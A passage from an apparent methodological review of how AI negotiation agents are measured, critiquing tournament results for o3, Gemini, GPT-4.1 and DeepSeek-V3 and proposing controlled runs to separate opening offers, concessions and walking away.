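The measured openings almost exactly match the settings, which confirms that the log and the formula work. They are weak evidence of the model's own style, because the model was copying a number from its instructions. The rest of the scripted behaviour did not carry over to the language model. The scripted hardliner almost never reached a deal, while the language model with the same label agreed in more than half its talks. Nguyen and colleagues infer that language models adopt less extreme positions than scripts. That may be right, but the two versions had different rules, because the prompts capped the concession in each round while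 the scripts followed fixed curves. A label such as "hardliner" in a prompt therefore does not produce a known behaviour, and only the scripted version can serve as a standard for calibration.

### Sampling error

When two agents negotiate over the same listings, analysts should compare them listing by listing. The width of the bargaining zone varies across listings, and subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each listing removes much of the resulting variation. Suppose surplus shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two agents' shares on the same listing have a correlation of 0.6. With 400 listings, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points without pairing and 1.3 points with it. Reaching 1.3 points without pairing would take 1,000 listings.

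For measures that require a deal, paired comparisons work only on listings where both agents reached a deal. The report should state how many such listings there are, since the excluded ones may be the hardest.

Repeated negotiations over the same listing are not independent. A model's 2,000 feasible negotiations in one role come from 400 listings with five counterparts each. If scores on the same listing have a correlation of 0.5, those 2,000 negotiations contain about as much information as 667 independent ones. In the freight study, the 6,750 negotiations with language-model carriers come from 225 combinations of load and carrier, each repeated 30 times. The published margin of ±1.0 points around the 75.8 percent deal rate matches a calculation that treats all 6,750 as independent, so it is probably too narrow. Resampling whole listings or loads, with all their negotiations kept together,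 gives a more realistic margin.

The tournament's 15,000 negotiations are enough to estimate quite precisely how o3 differs from GPT-4.1 on these goods and with this prompt. But a general claim, such as that models with bolder openings earn more, has a sample of only five models. With five models, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, however many times each model negotiated.

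## Reading the measures together and against results

Each model's average openings, concessions and rounds in the tournament can be compared with its results. The tables cover the 400 listings on which a deal was possible and order the models by surplus share. The "overall share" is surplus share multiplied by deal rate, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Seller | Surplus share | Deal rate | Overall share | Opening ratio | Concession fraction | Rounds |
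|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 3.04 | 0.55 | 6.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% | 2.06 | 0.43 | 7.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% | 2.07 | 0.52 | 6.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% | 2.14 | 0.54 | 6.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% | 1.97 | 0.50 | 5.98 |

| Buyer | Surplus share | Deal rate | Overall share | Gap closure | Concession fraction | Rounds |
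|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 7.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 0.34 | 0.52 | 6.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.72 |

Bergemann and colleagues conclude from these figures that o3 leads in both roles. As a seller it opens high and then concedes to close the deal, and as a buyer it holds firm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest buyer to concede, does worst on both surplus and deals. They take this as a warning against "helpful and agreeable" defaults for buying agents.

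o3's lead in deal rate as a seller is too small to rely on. It is 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4.1 and 0.7 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each rate has a standard error of about half a point even if all 2,000 negotiations are independent. Its lead in surplus share is much larger.

### The case for price discrimination

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to price discrimination, charging each buyer according to what that buyer is willing to pay. Suppose a seller who won't accept less than $900 meets two buyers, one able to pay $1,200 and the other $1,000. The seller doesn't know which is which.

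| Seller's method | Gain from the $1,200 buyer | Gain from the $1,000 buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $1,200 | $300 | No deal | $150 |
| Fixed price of $1,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Start high and come down until the buyer accepts | Up to $300 | Up to $100 | Up to $200 |

Coming down from a high price can therefore earn more than any fixed price without losing either buyer. This would explain how o3 could ask for three times its minimum and still close almost every deal, and why the concessions matter as much as the opening. A seller that opened high and never moved would lose the $1,000 buyer, and one that opened at $1,000 would get $200 less than the other buyer would pay.

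The same reasoning applies to the weak buyer and the firm seller. A buyer that raises its bids quickly shows how much it can pay, so the seller has less to discover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest seller to concede, kept a large share but had the lowest deal rate, which would be expected if it sometimes stops conceding before reaching a price the buyer can afford.

### Where the explanation falls short

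The main evidence that o3 adapts its price to the buyer is that it kept 88.4 percent of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7 percent when selling to a copy of itself. Both buyers had the same limits on the same listings, so the gap reflects how well they bargained. It is not evidence of price discrimination in the economic sense, which concerns how much buyers can pay.

Every seller also got different results from different buyers. The "spread" column gives the difference between each seller's best and worst average share across the five buyer models. The last two columns give the buyers' average share when their limits were in the lowest fifth and the highest fifth.

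| Seller | Opening ratio | Spread across buyer models | Buyers' share, lowest limits | Buyers' share, highest limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 20.7 points | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 23.2 points | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 28.7 points | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 19.8 points | 19.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 25.3 points | 41.0% | 57.7% |

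o3's spread is the second smallest, so a bold opening did not make its prices depend unusually strongly on the buyer.

The last two columns come closer to testing the price-discrimination account. If a seller charged everyone the same price for an item, buyers with higher limits would keep a larger share. DeepSeek-V3's results fit that pattern and o3's mostly don't, which favours the account. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also held richer buyers to about the same share as poorer ones, with openings only slightly bolder than DeepSeek-V3's. Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the buyer's budget from that of the item's value.

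A direct test would raise the buyer's limit while keeping the item and the seller's limit fixed. If the buyer could pay $100 more and the price rose by $100, the seller would be practicing perfect price discrimination. If the price did not change, the seller would effectively be charging a fixed price.

There is also a theoretical problem with starting high and coming down. A buyer able to pay $1,200 has no reason to do so if it expects the seller to come down to $1,000. Since buyers lost little by waiting in the tournament, this strategy can separate them by how much they can pay only if some of them fail to wait.

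Bold openings also fail to explain how often o3, as buyer, persuaded sellers to accept less than their own minimum. This happened in 50 of its 1,000 negotiations over the 200 listings where no worthwhile deal existed. GPT-4.1 accepted such deals 23 times in 200 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19 times. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to o3's aggressive openings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose gap closure on the feasible listings was slightly higher than o3's, never got a seller to accept less than its minimum. o3 conceded a little more slowly than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.47 against 0.51), but that difference seems too small to account for 50 bad deals against none. The messages may have mattered more, and none of the four measures covers them.

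### How openings and concessions combine

Readers need to know a seller's opening offer to judge its concession fraction. The next table shows what each seller would ask for a laptop if the seller had a limit of $600 and followed its average opening ratio and concession fraction exactly.

| Seller | First ask | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $1,824 | $1,151 | $848 | $712 |
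| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1,236 | $963 | $807 | $718 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,242 | $908 | $748 | $671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,284 | $915 | $745 | $667 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1,182 | $891 | $746 | $673 |

After its first concession, o3 is still asking 1.92 times its limit, while the supposedly firmer Gemini 2.5 Pro is asking 1.60 times, and o3 remains the more expensive seller until the third step. If o3 had opened at Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 2.06 and then asked the same 1.92, its concession fraction for that step would have been 0.13 instead of 0.55, making it look like the most stubborn seller in the tournament.

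These figures are approximate, because applying one average to another doesn't give the true average path and the published concession fractions cover only completed deals. Still, ranking the sellers by their ask after one step gives the same order as ranking them by surplus share, except that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose shares are nearly equal, swap places.

A similar calculation works for buyers. If the seller asks $1,400 and the buyer's limit is $1,200, o3's second bid would be about $1,017 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about $1,095. Flash's first bid would be only $28 higher than o3's ($882 against $854), so most of the difference comes from Flash's larger concession.

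Surplus is tied to these measures by definition. Let *D* be an agent's opening distance from its own limit, in zone widths, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be its concession fractions, counting an acceptance as the last concession. Then

surplus share = *D* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × …

In the laptop sale, the seller's share is 1.67 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50, and the buyer's is 0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50. An agent that gives up more of its room at each step must end with a smaller share unless it opened further away or made fewer concessions. A finding that fast conceders keep less therefore follows partly from the formula. Someone choosing a strategy needs to know whether a bolder opening makes the counterpart concede more or leave the negotiation, which the formula can't show.

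### What five models can support

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The results for the five models in the tournament are below.

| Measure | Correlation with surplus share | Correlation with deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opening ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Seller's concession fraction | 0.3 | 0.9 |
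| Rounds as seller | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gap closure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buyer's concession fraction | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rounds as buyer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so high correlations can easily arise by chance. Two unrelated measures would give a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction 35 percent of the time, and at least 0.9 about 8 percent of the time. Only a perfect 1 or −1 passes the usual 5 percent test.

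The buyers' concession fraction passes, but if all six measures were independent of each other and unrelated to surplus share, the chance that at least one would match it perfectly would still be about 10 percent. The match also depends on tiny differences. The three middle buyers have fractions of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and swapping DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 in the ranking would weaken the correlation to −0.9. The seller opening ratio's correlation with surplus share depends heavily on o3, falling from 0.6 to 0.2 without it.

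Neither the opening ratio nor the concession fraction is enough on its own to rank models by their surplus share as sellers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at almost the same ratio, 2.07 and 2.06, but their surplus shares were 57.7 and 72.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 had almost the same concession fraction, 0.54 and 0.55, but their shares were 57.6 and 77.0 percent.

Five models are also enough to disprove a general rule that sellers who open far above the others lose more deals. o3 opened far above every other seller and lost no more deals than they did, at least against these buyers. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer most likely to end without a deal, reached agreement in 91.5 percent of its talks with o3, compared with 83.3 percent of its talks with DeepSeek-V3, the seller with the most modest openings.

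### Training changed the results, but did it change the bargaining?

Changing one model and comparing it with its earlier version should give better evidence than comparing five different models. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first on example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives higher scores for better results. They conclude that the examples taught the models to scale their openings and concessions to the item's value.

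They infer this from surplus shares, which became more even across prices. The published results for the trained models don't include opening ratios, concession fractions or round counts, although the simulator recorded the offers needed to calculate them.

The omission matters because surplus share can rise without any change in offers. These are the results for Qwen3-14B selling to GPT-4.1:

| Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Overall share |
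|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
| After examples | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% |

Suppose the original model had received 20.8 percent of the surplus in half of its deals and 58 percent in the other half, for an average of 39.4 percent. It could have raised that average to 58 percent by making the same offers but walking away from the worse half, which would have left about half as many deals. The published figures are as consistent with walking away from poor deals as with bolder opening offers.

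Walking away can't fully explain the other three cases against GPT-4.1, because the overall share rose as well. For example, Qwen3-8B's overall share as a seller went from 26.0 to 42.5 percent. Its offers, acceptances or messages must have improved, but the results don't show which.

Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the gains. Its score gave no credit for surplus when the model walked away, even if no good deal was available, so closing a deal was usually the better choice. The deal rate recovered, plausibly because the models had begun conceding faster. The offer logs could confirm this or rule it out.

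### Do bold openings cause better prices?

Research on people gives good reason to think so. In Petrowsky and colleagues' pooled analysis, ambitious first offers led to much better terms but also to more failed talks. Evidence from eBay is larger in scale but harder to interpret, because the traders chose their own tactics. Backus and colleagues found that patient traders and experienced traders both did better there, but experienced traders may differ in many ways besides their opening offers.

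Green and Plunkett's trained eBay buyer came close to the best achievable result by bidding lower and bargaining longer than people did. Training favored these behaviors because they led to better results in a model built from past transactions. Because the buyer did both, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

For language models, the evidence consists mostly of correlations between the first price and the last. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, ran 100 price negotiations between copies of GPT-4 and found a rank correlation of 0.716, which they interpret as anchoring. But for each negotiation they drew a new production cost for the seller, from 20 to 40 units of currency, and a new maximum price for the buyer, from 60 to 80. A seller with a higher cost may both ask for more and need a higher final price.

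The seller's cost affects both the first offer and the final price, and that alone could produce the whole correlation between them. Suppose the seller's first offer is always its cost plus a fixed markup, and later haggling always brings the price to the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits. The first offer then has no influence on the final price, but the rank correlation between them would still be about 0.70, because half of the variation in the final price comes from the seller's cost.

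Liang and Xu report even higher correlations when the buyer opens, 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for total payment, but these have the same weakness. Buyers that opened already asked for nearly the right quantity for their level of demand. If every deal ended at the right quantity, the correlation would be nearly perfect without any anchoring.

Their results for sellers that open are more informative, because those sellers couldn't see the buyer's type. The correlations are lower.

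| Seller opens | Quantity | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| High-demand buyers | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Low-demand buyers | 0.269 | 0.478 |

The combined figures are lowest because deals with the two kinds of buyer moved in opposite directions from similar openings. For each kind of buyer, higher first demands went with higher final payments. Anchoring would explain this, but so would differences between the nine models and four patience settings, since a model that opens high may also hold out longer.

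Liang and Xu also found almost no benefit from going first. Buyers kept 54.1 percent of the surplus when they opened and 52.8 percent when they didn't. This differs from Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments with people, in which the side that opened did better. One possible reason is that the language models often asked for too little in their opening offers.

Among the newer models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro opened boldly and did well. Its first offers claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. Against flagship models from other companies, it kept 66.7 percent as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller, compared with 54.7 and 43.3 percent for GPT-5.2. When Gemini bargained with itself, the buyer kept 53.9 percent, as one would expect if two bold openings largely cancel out. Gemini's opponents and concessions also differed from GPT-5.2's, so these results are at best suggestive evidence that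 bold openings help.

Aggression can also backfire against a language model. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 players divide $100 over several turns, and in one version they told one player to be cunning and insulting. That player came out ahead in 82 percent of the games with a winner, whereas it almost never did without the instruction. But the aggressive player's average payoff stayed at about $49 because more talks failed. The instruction changed the player's tone as well as its demands, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opening offer, but it does show that models can walk away from a pushy counterpart or run out of time before reaching a deal.

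### A run that would test the opening

Bianchi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to offer the average of the last two prices. The laptop buyer did exactly this when it bid $1,050, halfway between its own $950 and the seller's $1,150. If both sides always followed the rule, the price would settle at

(first ask + 2 × first bid) / 3

An ask of $1,400 and a bid of $950 would lead to a price of $1,100. Raising the ask by $100 would then raise the price by $33 if the buyer's first bid stayed the same. If the buyer instead always bid 65 percent of the ask, the price would rise by $77. How much a seller gains from a higher opening ask therefore depends heavily on how the buyer chooses its first bid.

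To measure the effect directly, the evaluator can have software replace the seller's first ask with either $1,200 or $1,600, chosen at random, while keeping the limits at $900 and $1,200. The agents then continue as usual. Because the ask was assigned at random, any consistent difference in the results must come from it.

If prices in repeated negotiations have a standard deviation of $80, about 63 completed deals at each opening ask would usually be enough to detect a difference of $40. Detecting a fall in the deal rate from 95 to 90 percent would take about 430 negotiations at each ask. A small study can therefore detect that a bold opening raises the price but miss that it reduces the number of deals. The comparison should count failed negotiations as zero surplus, so that a higher price in fewer deals doesn't automatically look like an improvement.

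### When price is one term among ten

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, interior and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely tracked the first price either side proposed and was only weakly related to either side's price weight.

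This is better evidence of anchoring than the GPT-4 correlation in one respect. The permitted price ranges were the same in every negotiation, so a change in the seller's cost can't explain the link. But the software filled in missing terms from the previous offer, so an early price could persist because neither agent mentioned it again. Recalculating the link using only prices that the agents restated or changed would show how much of it remains.

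The study also shows that price measures can miss most of an agent's concessions. When buyer and seller wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior received almost no compensation in the price, less than $1,000 on average. A seller could therefore score zero on a price-based measure of concessions by holding its price steady, and still give the buyer nearly everything else.

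*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* uses two scores for each new offer. One measures how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed its counterpart wanted. The other measures whether the offer improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good trade, such as adding a luxury interior in return for a higher price, scores positively on both. When agents made concessions, the average score for their own priorities was usually close to zero or negative.

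Giving the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities did not fix the problem. The buyer's result improved by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 showed about the same gain for the buyer and a smaller loss for the seller.

When both agents had to state a trade before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for, their individual turns looked more strategic. Among Qwen agents that knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient. An agent's turns can therefore look more skilful while its results stay the same or get worse.

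### A guide to common profiles

Each combination of scores below has an obvious interpretation and at least one plausible alternative. The last column gives a run that would help tell them apart.

| Scores | Obvious interpretation | Rival explanations | Extra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with a bold opening, fast concessions and high surplus (o3) | It starts high so that it can come down | The first ask has no effect and the second does the work | Replace only the first ask, at random |
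| Seller with an ordinary opening, slow concessions, high surplus and more lost deals (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | It holds firm on purpose | Its buyers happen to give in first | Use a scripted buyer that repeats one bid inside the zone, and see whether the seller ever accepts |
| Buyer with fast concessions, few rounds, low surplus and lost deals (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | It is too agreeable | High asks pull its bids up, or it jumps close to its limit and then quits | Use scripted sellers that open at different prices and then hold at the same affordable one |
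| Slow concessions and many rounds | It is patient | It repeats itself without responding, or has no room left | Use a scripted counterpart that makes one large concession halfway through |
| No concessions and a deal within two turns | It is firm | Its opening was generous, or the counterpart accepts anything | Keep the limits and use a tougher counterpart |
| Higher surplus share but fewer deals after training (Qwen3-14B as seller) | It bargains better | It makes the same offers and walks away more often | Compare its offers on the same listings before and after training, then repeat with quitting disabled |
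| High surplus, and counterparts that break their own limits (o3 as buyer) | Its offers are aggressive | Its messages are persuasive or misleading | Repeat with messages removed |

The Gemini 2.5 Flash profile shows how such a run works. The buyer could have a limit of $1,200 and two scripted sellers. One opens at $1,400 and the other at $1,250, but both drop to $1,150 with their second offer and never move again. Accepting $1,150 would gain the buyer $50.

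- If the buyer is simply agreeable, it should make similar bids to both sellers and accept $1,150 without much resistance.
- If high asks pull its bids up, it should bid more against the seller that opened at $1,400.
- If it tends to quit once it has little left to concede, it should sometimes leave both sellers, even though $1,150 is a price it can afford.

Each result calls for a different fix. An agreeable buyer needs to concede more slowly, a buyer influenced by the seller's asking price needs to base its offers on its own limit, and a buyer that quits needs to compare the current offer with leaving without a deal.
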